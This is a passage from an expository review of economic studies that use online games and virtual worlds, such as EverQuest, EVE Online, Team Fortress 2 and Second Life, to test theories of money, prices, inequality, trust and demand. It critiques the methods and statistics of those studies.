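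Norrath is poor evidence for the other, much bolder lesson Slate drew from it, that real equality at the start could make much government intervention unnecessary. By Castronova's figures, a third of avatars had less than half the median wealth for their level. Norrath's non-player merchants would also buy any good in unlimited quantities, at prices the operator had set. Castronova compared them to employers, because their offers determined what hunters earned. By most standards, a guarantee of unlimited paid work would be a large government program.

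The program did leave some things open, including where players traded. Castronova asked players where they would go to sell an item quickly at a fair price. On 27 of the 40 servers they named a tunnel in a zone called East Commons, on 9 they named Greater Faydark, and on 4 the city of Freeport, although the map was the same on every server. Castronova later cited these meeting places as evidence of coordination. Traders want to be where other traders are, so several places would do equally well. Once everybody expects to meet in one of them, nobody gains by going elsewhere.

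Kosminsky (2010) made more systematic use of *World of Warcraft* servers, which ran the same program but had different populations. If the auction houses were highly competitive, prices should be steadier on servers with more players, and goods for advanced avatars should cost more where such avatars made up a larger share of the population. Kosminsky also checked for easy profits. Players could turn three Lesser Planar Essences into one Greater Planar Essence, or back again, at no cost, so a Greater Essence should sell for three times as much as a Lesser one.

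Kosminsky examined thirty days of auction prices and concluded that the economy behaved in most respects like a highly competitive real market. Prices differed between servers, which the program alone cannot explain because every server ran the same one. Different kinds of players might have chosen different servers, since they could see whether a server's population was low, medium or high before choosing it.

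### Money and prices

The EverQuest II study also looked at the quantity theory of money, which starts from this equation:

`MV = PY`

M is the amount of money and V is its velocity, the number of times each coin is spent in a given period. P is the price level and Y is real output, the quantity of goods sold. Suppose 1,000 coins each change hands five times a year and players buy 500 swords. They spend 5,000 coins in total, so a sword costs 10 coins.

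Both sides of the equation describe the same purchases, so it is true by definition. It becomes a theory when economists also assume that V is stable and that extra money does not change Y in the long run. If the number of coins then doubles to 2,000, the price of a sword should rise to 20. In general, 1% more money should mean 1% higher prices.

Prices in EverQuest II moved in the same direction as the money supply. On one server they rose by more than 50% in five months, which the researchers attributed to an influx of money and changes in population. But Rempel notes that the researchers ran no regressions, so they did not establish how close the relationship was to one for one. According to Williams, countries at war and developing nations have seen similar volatility, though the causes may be different.

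The original Norrath had the opposite problem, falling prices. Castronova's price index of 29 goods fell by 29% between the last quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. Armor and weapons never wore out, so each one that hunters brought back added to a permanent stock. Prices fell until they reached what non-player merchants would pay. Castronova weighted all 29 goods equally because nobody knew what a typical player bought, so the 29% figure is rough.

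Rempel's undergraduate thesis used a much longer record, 97 months of data from EVE Online ending in March 2020. Its results are a long way from the quantity theory's predictions:

| Change that goes with 1% more money | Quantity theory | Rempel's estimate for EVE |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal output (PY) | +1% | +1.25% |
| Prices, whole period | +1% | −0.19% |
| Prices before November 2016 | +1% | −0.52% |
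| Prices after November 2016 | +1% | +0.39% |

Over the whole period, the amount of money grew, prices fell, and real output rose considerably. Rempel attributes the lower prices and higher output to the expansions CCP kept releasing, which let players produce more efficiently. Economists call such improvements technology shocks, and according to real business cycle theory, they are a main cause of booms and slumps. In November 2016, CCP introduced a free version of the game. Rempel suggests that the newcomers it attracted helped raise prices, because they had to earn currency and buy equipment.

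These estimates do not refute the quantity theory. Rempel treated velocity as constant, although the thesis shows it drifting downward as the number of players fell. The estimate for output doesn't fit a constant velocity either. Velocity equals nominal output divided by money, so it must rise if output grows by 1.25% when money grows by 1%. Allowing for a break in November 2016 raised the share of price variation the model explained from 33% to 84%, but Rempel placed the break roughly when prices stopped falling, which makes the better fit less impressive. Also, any two series that drift for eight years can look related when neither affects the other.

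A more basic difficulty is that players create the money themselves. A player who spends an evening shooting pirates may bring both new ISK and new goods into the game, so busy months will have more money and more output even if neither causes the other. The quantity theory is about what happens when the money supply grows independently of output, as it would if CCP doubled every player's balance overnight, and these data can't show that.

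Real economies have a version of the same problem. Rempel cites the economists Robert King and Charles Plosser, who found that much of the link between money and economic activity came from bank deposits. EVE has no banks, so a similar correlation there must have another cause.

### Goods that became money

In *Aggregate Dynamics in a Large Virtual Economy*, Baumer and Kephart (2015) studied Team Fortress 2, a game without an official currency. In this team shooting game from Valve, players collect weapons, hats and other items. They could buy items from Valve with a credit card, but until the end of 2012 they could trade with one another only by barter. Their data cover more than 70 million barter trades by 4.3 million people between August 2011 and May 2013.

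Barter is awkward because each trader has to find somebody who has the item they want and will accept what they offer. Players made it easier by accepting a few items as payment. Low-value goods usually sold for metal, which players get by destroying weapons. Mid-value goods sold for keys, which open crates with random prizes inside, and the most valuable goods sold for Bill's Hats or Earbuds, two former promotional items. Players needed more than one kind of money because they couldn't split a key to make smaller payments.

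Economists have long argued that money arose from barter in a similar way, but these traders had used money all their lives. Valve had also made some items more suitable as money than others. It sold keys for $2.49 each, which tied their value to the dollar, and let players exchange three pieces of one metal for one of the next grade at no cost, so the metals worked much like small change. Baumer and Kephart took their list of money goods from players' price guides and left the question of how those goods became money to later work. Valve paid for part of the research and had the right to review the paper before submission.

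The closest real-world parallel to money emerging in a game may be the prisoner-of-war camp that the economist R. A. Radford described in 1945, where cigarettes served as money. Like the players, the prisoners already knew what money was for, so neither case can show how people who had never seen money would invent it.

Because the game had several kinds of money, price trends depended on which one was used to measure them. The supply of metal grew faster than the number of players, and the price of a key rose from slightly over two pieces of refined metal to nearly six. Players who were used to paying metal for cheap items did not raise their offers to match, so those items became cheaper in terms of keys. Baumer and Kephart measured prices in keys and found deflation from October 2012, though measuring in metal would have shown keys becoming much more expensive.

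Baumer and Kephart suggest that traders could have profited from the mismatch but found the extra swaps too much trouble. Between October 2012 and May 2013, goods that always sold for metal fell in price by nearly 19 percentage points more than goods that never did, but this difference in payment explained less than 2% of the variation in price changes.

Players speculated too. In January 2013 Valve announced that in two weeks it would stop adding new copies of nine items to the game, including a hat called the Fancy Fedora. The fedora's price rose by about 120% and then fell back almost as fast, because more than 180,000 already existed. This resembles a speculative bubble in a real market. But a fedora normally cost about a fifth of a key, or 50 cents, and people may be much more careful with their savings.

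### Paying for quality and for a label

Hedonic pricing theory treats the price of a good as the combined value of its qualities. For a house, these might include its size, age and location. Hoefman and colleagues tested the theory on 396 of EVE's ship parts, in 16 classes, and their best model has this form:

`ln P = α + ΣβF + γR + δG`

P is the price of a part, and ln P is its natural logarithm. The Fs are performance characteristics, such as how much damage a part adds or how much computing power it uses. R is a rarity score, and G is the rank of a colored label that shows how exclusive the part is. The other letters are numbers the researchers estimate from the data. Because of the logarithm, each extra point of quality multiplies the price instead of adding a fixed sum.

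A simpler model, in which performance added fixed sums to the price, explained about half of the variation in price. Letting performance multiply the price instead raised this to 79.5%, and including rarity and the label raised it to 95%. Each class contained only 14 to 43 parts, and a formula with several characteristics can fit so few prices partly by luck, but a standard correction for this lowers the 95% only to about 94%.

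Hoefman and colleagues interpret the extra money players pay for rarity and labels as the price of social status. They argue that famous brands may therefore keep their high prices even when buyers know exactly what they are getting. This is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, since players paid much more for the more exclusive of two identical parts.

The evidence on motives is weaker. Parts counted as rare when few changed hands each day, but a high price can itself keep sales low. Some buyers may be collectors who don't care what others think, and others may hope to resell at a profit. CCP could learn more by hiding the labels from everyone but a part's owner. Buyers who wanted to impress other players would then stop paying extra, while private collectors would keep doing so.

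### Inequality

Pardus is a free browser game in which players trade, build factories and fight in space, with no set goal. *Virtual social science* (Thurner, 2018) reports about 16,000 active players a day. In a 2005 poll, four fifths of players were under 30, and about 90% of the game's characters are male.

*Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* (Fuchs and Thurner, 2014) calculated players' wealth on day 1,200 of the game Pardus and compared its distribution with official figures for the United Kingdom in 2005 and Sweden in 2007. Pardus had a Gini index of 0.65, on a scale from 0, when everyone is equally wealthy, to 1, when one person owns everything. Many Western countries have a similar index.

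The curves also had similar shapes. From the middle of the distribution up to the richest tenth, they were roughly exponential, meaning that the number of people above a given level of wealth falls by the same proportion each time that level rises by a fixed amount. Among the richest 5%, they followed a power law, in which the number falls by the same proportion each time the level doubles.

The resemblance ends at the very top, because Pardus has no super-rich. The higher the exponent of a power law, the faster the rich become scarce as wealth increases. In Pardus it was 2.46, slightly above the real-world values that Fuchs and Thurner collected, which ranged from 0.7 to 2.44. The game's rules probably explain much of this. Players get only 5,000 "action points" a day, may own only a limited number of factories, and have no banks to borrow from. A rich person in Sweden, by contrast, can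 hire managers, take out loans and buy any number of companies.

Even where the curves match, the causes may differ. In one model that Fuchs and Thurner describe, a computer repeatedly picks two people at random and moves a fixed sum from one to the other, unless the payer would fall too far into debt. Nobody in the model works, invests or has any talent, yet the swaps produce an exponential curve. In a different model, everyone's wealth grows or shrinks by a random percentage while some of it passes between people. This produces a power law among the rich, with the following exponent:

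`α = 1 + J/σ²`

J is the strength of exchange between people, and σ measures how much their luck varies. The exponent found in Pardus requires J/σ² to equal 1.46. That ratio could come from strong exchange and widely varying luck, or from weak exchange and luck that varies little. Nobody could tell these cases apart from the curve, or tell whether the similar curves in Pardus and Sweden came from the same combination of exchange and luck.

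### Telling the causes apart

Records of individual players can rule out some explanations of differences in wealth. Fuchs and Thurner found that people who joined Pardus early tended to gain wealth faster than those who joined later. Rich players had many trading partners, and players outside any social group of at least three members were significantly poorer. None of this should matter if wealth changes only through random swaps, so the simplest model fails. It's still unclear whether belonging to a group makes players rich or groups recruit players who are already doing well.

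According to the gravity model, trade between two economies increases with their size and decreases with the distance between them. In its simplest form, the model implies that small economies trade a larger share of what they produce. Rempel examined 64 of EVE's regions over about 46 months and found that those with higher output were indeed less open to trade. But measures of openness usually divide trade by output, so the division alone can create part of this pattern.

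Distance is a stricter test, and EVE did not fit the model's prediction. Once Rempel accounted for a region's safety, its distance from the center of the game's universe, which is close to the main trading hub, made no significant difference. Rempel compares danger in EVE to a national border, which also discourages trade. The comparison seems plausible, since haulers worried about pirates may avoid dangerous regions.

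To separate the effects of the program from those of the players, researchers need to vary one while holding the other fixed. They can compare EVE players from different countries, who all play under the same rules, or study how a tax in the fantasy game RuneScape affected an existing population. The new EverQuest II server would have been more informative if Sony had also opened one with half the usual rewards for hunting. If the totals had simply halved, that would have suggested the program was responsible. If players had hunted for longer or switched to crafting, researchers could have learned something from the totals about how players respond to incentives.

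To test why some players become rich, a game's operator could take away everyone's property and restart the game. Many of the same players would become rich again if skill or good trading partners had made them rich the first time, but if it had been luck, they would be no more likely than anyone else to do so.

No government will try this, but records that follow the same people for many years could show whether fortunes persist in a similar way. Few countries collect them. Fuchs and Thurner consulted a list of 158 countries and territories, of which 149 taxed income and only seven taxed wealth. Sweden abolished its wealth tax in 2007.

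## Comparing players with people outside the game

Two economies can produce matching statistics even if the people in them behave differently. Researchers have tested whether players behave like other people by giving both groups the same task. They have also looked for links between what players do in a game and the conditions they live in outside it. Both approaches need a fair comparison group, which is often harder to find than the players.

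### Five standard games in Second Life

Most of the paired experiments took place in Second Life, a virtual world from Linden Lab. It has no quests or levels. Its users, called residents, socialize, build things and sell them to one another. Their currency, the Linden dollar, trades against the US dollar at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can pay residents immediately in money that has value outside Second Life.

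For *Virtual world experimentation*, Chesney, Chuah and Hoffmann (2009) took their own avatars to busy locations half an hour before each session and invited whoever was there. Volunteers sat in a virtual laboratory, in cubicles that blocked their view of one another, and played one of five games that economists often use. The researchers compared the volunteers' choices with published results from ordinary laboratories.

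| Game | What people decide | Residents | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum (64 people) | One person offers a share of $11.50; if the other refuses, both get nothing | Average offer 46% | 44% to 45% |
| Dictator (60) | One person divides $3.90; the other has no say | Average gift 43% | Students 24% to 25%, older groups 33% and 45% |
| Public good (32) | Each of four people splits $1.50 between themselves and a fund that pays every member 0.4 times its total | Average contribution 50% | 33% to 44% |
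| Guessing (31) | Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100; the one closest to 0.7 times the average wins | First-round average 50 | 36 in the closest comparison |
| Minimum effort (31) | Everyone picks a number from 1 to 7; all can earn more if the lowest number is high, but exceeding the lowest costs money | Average choice 4.4 | 2.7 to 3.8 |

Chesney and colleagues found no significant and systematic difference overall. The ultimatum game results support that conclusion well, but in the dictator game residents gave nearly twice as much as students usually do. The researchers attribute this to age, since their residents averaged 32 and older people tend to give more. They used an older group as their benchmark, which is fair, but a comparison with students would have shown a large difference. The residents also typed their offers directly to an experimenter, whereas laboratories usually collect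 forms in a stack. In Levitt and List's model, this extra scrutiny would make people more generous.

In the public good game, residents contributed about 6 percentage points more than the laboratory group that the researchers used for their tests. The groups had only 32 and 40 people, and contributions varied a great deal between individuals, so the data are consistent with residents contributing anywhere from 5 points less to 18 points more. The lack of a statistically significant difference is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

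The minimum effort game resembles a meeting that can't start until everyone has arrived, where being punctual helps only if the others are punctual too. Second Life residents chose significantly higher numbers than people in the benchmark study. But there were also signs that two laboratory studies of this game produced different results, so the mismatch is not strong evidence against Second Life as a research setting.

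In the guessing game, a person who expects the others to average 50 should choose 35. A person who expects the others to choose 35 should choose about 25, and so on down to zero. The residents' first choices averaged 50, as they would if everyone had picked at random, but over ten rounds they fell much as the comparison group's did. Chesney and colleagues suggest that residents knew nothing about the people behind the other avatars and so had little reason to expect careful reasoning from them. If so, a single encounter between strangers in a virtual world may be a poor predictor of how the same people behave once they have some experience of each other.

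The researchers also gave 113 residents a questionnaire about values from the European Social Survey, which samples the general population. The residents' average profile correlated at about 0.70 with that of the European public, compared with 0.64 for a small group of British students and about 0.94 for a typical European country. Residents may therefore represent the public slightly better than students do, but their profile was much closer to the students', with a correlation of 0.90, than to the public's.

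### Separating the people from the setting

Chesney and colleagues had no laboratory group of their own, so any difference they found could have come from the residents, the avatars or the details of the older studies. Fiedler and Haruvy (2009), in *The lab versus the virtual lab and virtual field*, partly addressed this problem by recruiting both students and residents for a trust game.

In a trust game, a proposer receives some money and decides how much to send to a responder. The experimenter triples whatever the proposer sends, and the responder decides how much to give back. If people cared only about money, responders would return nothing, and proposers would foresee this and send nothing. In this experiment, each person started with about €2.50 to €2.70.

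Forty students in Munich played the game without meeting anyone first. Another 136 first chatted in small groups for 15 minutes, through avatars in a Second Life room, about subjects such as childhood birthdays or the world's largest cities. The 216 residents had the same kind of chat from wherever they were.

| Group | Share of starting money sent | Share of responder's total returned |
|---|---|---|
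| Students, no chat | 50.5% | 34.7% |
| Students, chat through avatars | 74.5% | 38.2% |
| Residents, chat through avatars | 59.5% | 29.1% |

Students who had chatted sent 24 percentage points more than students who had not. Residents sent 15 points less than the students who had chatted. Comparing residents only with the students who had not chatted would have shown a gap of just 9 points and hidden two larger effects that partly cancel out. A close match between residents and published laboratory results could hide differences in the same way.

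The 24 points may not be due to avatars, because the first group of students also had no conversation of any kind. The 15 points are hard to interpret too. Residents sent and returned less even after Fiedler and Haruvy adjusted for age and gender. But the students sat in a laboratory with monitors close by, while a resident's monitor could have been on another continent. The payments were also high compared with Second Life wages, and a world with so much buying and selling may attract less generous people. A group of students playing from home would have helped separate the effect of the laboratory from the effect of being a student.

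Residents sent less money than the students did, although they rated their trust in their partners slightly higher on a questionnaire. A researcher who had relied on the questionnaire would have expected residents to send more.

### Trust for 38 cents

Atlas and Putterman (2010), in *Trust among the Avatars*, ran a trust game in an automated Second Life laboratory. Participants came from at least 39 countries, most of them through a classified ad. Each started with 100 Linden dollars, worth 38 cents. Proposers sent 52% of their money on average, the same share as in the original laboratory experiment, where people started with $10. Responders received triple the amount sent and returned 47% of it, compared with 30% in the original. A proposer breaks even when the responder returns a third, so sending money was profitable in Second Life but slightly unprofitable in the original experiment.

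This seems to contradict Fiedler and Haruvy, whose residents returned less than students. Part of the contradiction comes from how the two teams calculated returns. Fiedler and Haruvy divided the amount returned by everything the responder held, including the starting money. Using rough averages, their residents' 29% is about 45% of the tripled money, close to Atlas and Putterman's 47%. By the same conversion, the Munich students who had chatted returned about 55%. Residents in the two experiments therefore returned similar shares, and the studies reached opposite conclusions because they compared residents with different laboratory groups.

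Ninety-three percent of participants agreed that the range of possible earnings was reasonable, although 38 cents may sound too small to influence anyone. More than half had jobs in Second Life, where they earned an average of 65 cents an hour, about a twentieth of what they reported earning outside it. The average participant made more in twenty minutes of the experiment than in an hour at such a job. People seem to judge pay partly by what is normal in the setting, which supports Williams's emphasis on how large the stakes feel. Still, the low dollar value may have made it easier for responders to be generous.

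Atlas and Putterman also varied the room and the instructions. Proposers sent 70% of their money when a photograph of two pandas hung on the wall, but 49% when the picture showed fish, chosen to encourage caution. Sending fell to 33% when two extra sentences explained that a selfish responder would keep everything, compared with 59% when the extra sentences explained how both people could double their money. Each version had only about 25 pairs, so these figures are imprecise, but the differences between versions were much larger than the difference between Second Life and the original laboratory. Commercial games are full of pictures and text that suggest danger or friendship, and these could affect how much players trust each other, regardless of what kind of people they are.

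### How close avatars stand

Researchers can study some social habits just by watching. For *The Unbearable Likeness of Being Digital* (Yee, Bailenson and colleagues, 2007), six assistants spent seven weeks touring Second Life and running a script that recorded where nearby avatars stood and which way they faced. The researchers analyzed 835 pairs of avatars standing within 3.66 meters of each other.

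People who have to stand close together, as in an elevator, often avoid each other's eyes. Avatars showed the same tendency, although their users moved them with a keyboard and mouse. But distance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how directly two avatars faced each other.

The evidence on gender is less convincing. Yee and colleagues report that pairs of male avatars stood farther apart than pairs of female avatars, as they had predicted, but the difference was only two centimeters (2.36 versus 2.34 meters). Mixed pairs stood closest, at 2.09 meters, whereas the theory behind the prediction put them between the other two. In a review of 110 studies of physical distance, only 27 had supported that theory, so there was no settled pattern outside Second Life for the avatars to match. Yee and colleagues also used the gender of the avatars, which may differ from that of the people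 controlling them.

### Players' countries and their behavior in EVE

Experiments like these involve at most a few hundred people for less than an hour. In *On the connection between real-world circumstances and online player behaviour*, Belaza, Ryckebusch and colleagues (2020) instead used EVE Online's records of what players did over months and years. They averaged this behavior by country for up to 106 countries and compared the averages with national figures on unemployment, inflation, exchange rates and violence.

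There was good reason to expect unemployment to matter. A subscription to EVE cost $15 or €15 a month, but players could also pay for it with ISK, the game's currency, by buying an item called PLEX from other players. Someone with little money and plenty of free time would gain most from earning the subscription in the game, and would have to spend ISK carefully to do so.

The results fit this prediction. Players from countries with higher unemployment bought smaller quantities, paid lower prices, and made more sales relative to their purchases. The gap between their selling and buying prices was also smaller, which Belaza and colleagues interpret as more efficient trading.

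They describe a similar pattern for players from countries with weak currencies, but their estimates contradict part of it. Their exchange-rate index is higher for stronger currencies, and players paid less and bought less as it rose. Players with weak currencies therefore paid more and bought more, which is the opposite of caution. Only their narrower gap between selling and buying prices fits the paper's account. The estimates also gave no clear support to a third prediction, that players who live with inflation would raise their prices in the game.

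All these relationships are also very weak. R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, was 0.02 for both unemployment and inflation, and 0.04 for exchange rates. An R² of 0.02 means that using all five of the paper's trading measures to guess countries' unemployment rates would give a typical error only about 1% smaller than guessing the average rate every time.

Such weak relationships can be statistically significant because the models used about 1,500 observations. These came from at most 106 countries, so the same countries must appear many times. Repeated observations of one country aren't independent, and a regression that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its estimates.

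#### Violence at home and in the game

For violence, the researchers used an index of terrorism and the Global Peace Index, which also reflects factors such as homicides, prison populations and the size of armed forces. R² was higher here, between 0.11 and 0.23. In every model, players from more violent countries scored lower for aggression toward other players. They scored higher for destroying computer-controlled ships, but this was statistically significant only in the fullest models, which also accounted for players' friendships and productive work.

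Attacks on other players fall as violence in the players' home countries rises. A researcher who ranked countries by these attacks would therefore tend to label peaceful countries as violent, and more data would not correct the error. A weak positive relationship would be a less serious problem, because a researcher could treat the attacks as a crude indicator of violence and try to improve it with more data.

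Belaza and colleagues suggest that players may use the game to release aggression that might otherwise come out elsewhere. They also suggest that fighting other players is a social activity, while destroying computer-controlled ships reflects violence outside the game. Either explanation could be true, but if players can bring violence into the game or release it there, both a positive and a negative correlation would seem to confirm that violence inside and outside the game are connected. A useful theory would have predicted the direction of the correlation in advance.

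The safety valve explanation also conflicts with another argument in the paper. Belaza and colleagues reason that a country must influence its players, and not the reverse, because players are such a small part of the population. For the same reason, players who vent their anger in EVE could hardly make a whole country more peaceful.

The measure of aggression may explain both signs. A player's score for aggression toward other players is the number of fights the player starts minus the number in which somebody else attacks them. Ukrainian players scored slightly higher than British players for attacking others (0.44 against 0.41 on a standardized scale), but the gap was larger for being attacked (0.67 against 0.57), so they counted as less aggressive overall. The negative relationship could partly mean that other players attack people from violent countries more often.

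Destroying computer-controlled pirates is one of the main ways to earn ISK. Ukrainian players scored 1.56 for this activity and British players −0.17. A Ukrainian who shoots pirates every evening may be doing it to earn next month's subscription rather than out of aggression. If poorer countries also tend to be more violent, the positive relationship could come from players' need for money.

#### Why a country average does not describe a person

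Even a strong correlation across countries need not hold for the individuals in them. Suppose that in a peaceful country, a tenth of the players have experienced violence. They attack other players 12 times a month, and the rest attack 10 times, for an average of 10.2. In a violent country, half the players have experienced violence. They attack 8 times a month, and the rest attack 6 times, for an average of 7. The violent country has the lower average, even though players who have experienced violence attack more than the rest in both countries.

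Within each country, players who have experienced violence attack more often than their neighbors. The second country has more violence but a lower average number of attacks. Something else about it makes everyone there attack less, perhaps the cost of replacing a lost ship relative to local wages. Concluding from the two averages that violence makes players gentler would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a pattern among groups also holds for individuals.

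Selection makes the problem worse, because EVE has more players per head in rich countries than in poor ones, and people in poor countries who own a suitable computer may live in the safest neighborhoods. A country's homicide rate may therefore be a poor measure of the danger its players face. The threshold for including a country was only 15 players, and lowering it to 10 roughly halved the R² of the fullest model using the peace index.

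Belaza and colleagues recommend sending questionnaires to individual players, which would show whether unemployed players trade more carefully than employed players from the same country. To test whether the need to earn a subscription is the cause, CCP could change the price of PLEX for only some players, much as Castronova's Arden experiment changed the price of a potion in one version of a game.

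### Whether large payments remove mistakes

Critics of evidence from games and laboratories often argue that people would choose differently if more money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this argument in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000 shillings (about $130), more than the typical participant's monthly income. Participants also answered some questions with no bonus.

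The questions covered four well-known cognitive biases, or systematic errors of reasoning. One is base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer and a test detects 8 of them, but it is also positive for 95 of the 990 women without cancer. Of the 103 women with a positive result, only 8 have cancer, or about 8%. Most people give a much higher figure.

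The other tasks tested whether an irrelevant number influenced people's estimates, whether they could choose the right cards to check a rule, and whether they accepted an answer that seemed obvious but was wrong. In an example of the last kind, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10.

Students offered a chance at a large bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions than those offered a small one, so they were evidently trying harder. Their answers showed a statistically significant improvement only on questions like the one about the bat and ball, and that improvement was small. Even with the large bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong across the tasks. A group of 68 researchers and students had predicted that raising the bonus from small to large would improve results by an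 average of 25%.

This experiment gives some reason to think that a player who misjudges the odds of losing a ship in EVE would also misjudge odds with a month's income at stake. Low stakes therefore weaken evidence from games about errors of reasoning less than critics tend to assume. But each student answered only four questions in about an hour, while a person with a large sum at risk outside the laboratory can ask for advice or spend weeks learning. The students also had nothing to lose, whereas a pilot who misjudges a battle loses the ship.

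The result from Enke and colleagues does not extend to bargaining and generosity. They chose questions with objectively correct answers, and they cite research in which large stakes dramatically changed other kinds of behavior. In the ultimatum game, for example, very high stakes move people toward the selfish choices that simple economic theory predicts. The objection that the stakes were too small applies more strongly to the dictator and trust games in Second Life, because they measured how much people would give up for others when giving cost little.

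### Players who need the money

The same reward can matter far more to one player than to another. A $15 subscription costs three days' pay for someone who earns $5 a day, and less than an hour's pay for someone who earns $20 an hour. The first player can save that money by paying with PLEX, but getting the PLEX takes time in the game.

Some people have earned an income from a game. During Venezuela's economic collapse in the late 2010s, some Venezuelans collected gold in RuneScape and sold it to other players for money that held its value better than the bolívar. Tyler Cowen's objection that people play for fun and work for money does not apply to them, because they played to earn money.

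Even with high stakes, these sellers are not representative. They took up the work because they needed money and had few better options, and many presumably spent their time repeating whichever task paid best. Their behavior may be good evidence about piecework or informal labor, but it is less useful for understanding how people spend their leisure or savings. They also affect the evidence about everyone else. If one person sells gold to buy food and another buys it to save time on a hobby, the market price depends on both of them, so it does not show how either would behave in a market of people like themselves.

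A currency collapse could help researchers separate the effect of stakes from the effect of selection. When the bolívar lost value, income in dollars became more important to Venezuelan players, while little changed for Norwegians on the same servers. Researchers could follow people who were playing before the collapse and see whether the Venezuelans' trading changed more than the Norwegians'. The comparison would be imperfect because the crisis also affected Venezuelans' free time, the reliability of their electricity and whether they stayed in the country.

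### Gold farmers and drug traffickers

Players who collect game currency to sell it are often called gold farmers, and they have reason to hide where an operator bans them. In *Dark Gold*, Keegan, Ahmad and colleagues (2010) compared trading among gold farmers in EverQuest II with contacts among members of Caviar, a real drug-trafficking network.

According to The Escapist, in both networks, members with many contacts tended to deal with members who had few, a pattern called disassortative mixing. This could help a secret organization survive, because discovering one central member would not lead directly to other central members.

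Keegan and colleagues also simulated removing members from each network. Boing Boing's *Similarities between gold farming networks and drug dealing networks* (2010) reported that both could lose many members, whether chosen at random or deliberately targeted, before breaking into disconnected pieces. The farmers' network was even harder to break up when it included the legitimate players who traded with them, so lawful trade seems to have kept the farmers connected as well as hidden them.

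The researchers overstated their case when they called the similar mixing pattern "key evidence" that behavior in virtual worlds maps onto behavior outside. A lawful wholesaler also deals with many small shops that have few dealings with one another, so a division of labor could produce the same pattern without a need for secrecy. Ahmad later co-wrote the paper that criticized comparisons between guilds and street gangs, and much the same criticism applies here. The comparison would be more convincing if the farmers' network resembled the traffickers' network more than it resembled a network of lawful wholesalers.

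Incomplete records are another problem. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018), a later study of these black markets, explains that a sale for real money can look just like a gift to a friend, because the payment happens outside the game. The operator therefore can't identify every farmer. Police records of a drug network have gaps too, and the missing members may be those who hid best. Two networks could look alike partly because investigators tend to find the same sort of people in both.

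A game operator's records allow research on secret organizations at a scale that would be unethical or impractical outside a game. According to *Sic Transit Gloria Mundi Virtuali*, a talk on the same comparison, the inference depends on people facing similar motives and constraints in both places. But the risks clearly differ. A gold farmer who gets caught can open another account, while a trafficker may go to prison or be killed and so has much more reason to limit contacts.

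An operator could test whether secrecy shapes the farmers' network by banning farmers more often on some servers than on others. If it does, farmers on the stricter servers should have fewer contacts or rely more on go-betweens, while ordinary merchants' trading patterns should change much less.

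## Experiments and rule changes inside games

Observational studies can seldom establish what causes a difference in players' behavior, because players who differ in one way usually differ in others too. Experiments that change a price or a rule for some players but not for others remove much of this doubt. For example, an operator could ban gold farmers more often on some servers than on others.

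Comparing players who face a rule change with players who don't is most reliable when chance decides who faces it. Such an experiment puts similar people under different rules, unlike the replicated EverQuest II server, which had different people playing under the same rules. Whether the result holds outside the game remains uncertain, because the players may differ from the target population and both groups share the rest of the game's rules.

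### One potion at two prices

In *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World*, Castronova, Bell and colleagues (2008) tested whether people playing as elves and dwarves still follow the law of demand, which says that people buy less of a good when its price rises and nothing else changes. Many skeptics had told the team that a fantasy setting would invalidate such theories.

The team built a small world called Arden, based on Shakespeare's *Richard III*, in which players put down riots in London and fought ghosts in the Tower. Players collected gold and spent it with non-player merchants, four of whom sold a potion that restored up to 8 points of a character's health. A new character might have only 12 points, and a player whose character ran out had to fight through the area again from the start.

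The day before the experiment, the team saved a copy of Arden and raised the potion's price in the copy from 15 gold to 30. Forty-three students from two Indiana University courses on video games played for course credit. The last digit of each student's Social Security number decided which world they entered, and nobody told them there were two. Each merchant stocked 1,000 potions, so neither world could run out.

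| | Cheap world | Expensive world |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a potion | 15 gold | 30 gold |
| Students | 22 | 21 |
| Potions sold | 597 | 324 |
| Potions per student | 27.14 | 15.43 |
| Gold spent on potions per student | 407 | 463 |

Economists summarize such a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price. Castronova and colleagues calculated it like this:

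`(15.43 − 27.14) / 27.14 = −43.1%`

`−43.1% / +100% = −0.431`

The answer depends on which world comes first in the calculation. Going from the expensive world to the cheap one, the price falls by 50% and purchases rise by 75.9%, which gives an elasticity of −1.52 from the same potions. Logarithms avoid the problem because they treat a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite changes:

`ln(15.43 / 27.14) / ln(30 / 15) = −0.565 / 0.693 = −0.81`

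The choice of formula matters to anyone who uses the estimate elsewhere. Many economic models assume that elasticity is the same at every price. In such a model, an elasticity of −0.431 implies that doubling the price cuts purchases by 26%, but doubling it in Arden cut them by 43%. An elasticity of −0.81 would match the Arden result.

Castronova and colleagues considered their figure normal because most of the real-world estimates Castronova had seen were between −2.0 and −0.05. The logarithmic figure is also in that range, but almost any estimate would be, because in a model with constant elasticity the range covers every fall in purchases from 3% to 75% when a price doubles.

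The difference between the worlds also may not have been statistically significant. The software didn't record who bought each potion, so the team counted what was left on the merchants' shelves. That gave them an average for each world but no measure of how much purchases varied between students. They assumed a standard deviation of half the average, which produced a t-statistic of 3.50, above the significance threshold of about 2. If the standard deviation had equaled the average, the t-statistic would have been 1.75. Purchases often vary that much, since a few people stock up heavily while others buy almost nothing. The test also assumes that students' purchases were independent, although students could play in groups.

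Even with perfect records, the law of demand would be an easy test to pass. A player who always spent 400 gold on potions would buy 27 at the lower price and 13 at the higher one, without comparing alternatives. Castronova and colleagues cite experiments in which even pigeons responded to prices. The drop in purchases at the higher price in Arden should therefore occur almost anywhere, but its size depends on the game's rules. If defeated characters had lost all their equipment, players would probably have kept buying potions at 30 gold.

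### Discounts for 14 million players

King Digital, the maker of Candy Crush Saga, gives its games away and sells gold bars that help players advance. Levitt and List, the economists who had questioned how far laboratory results generalize, worked with colleagues and the company on a much larger price experiment, described in *Quantity discounts on a virtual good* (2016). They varied the discount for buying many bars at once among more than 14 million players, who were ordinary customers deciding whether to spend their own money.

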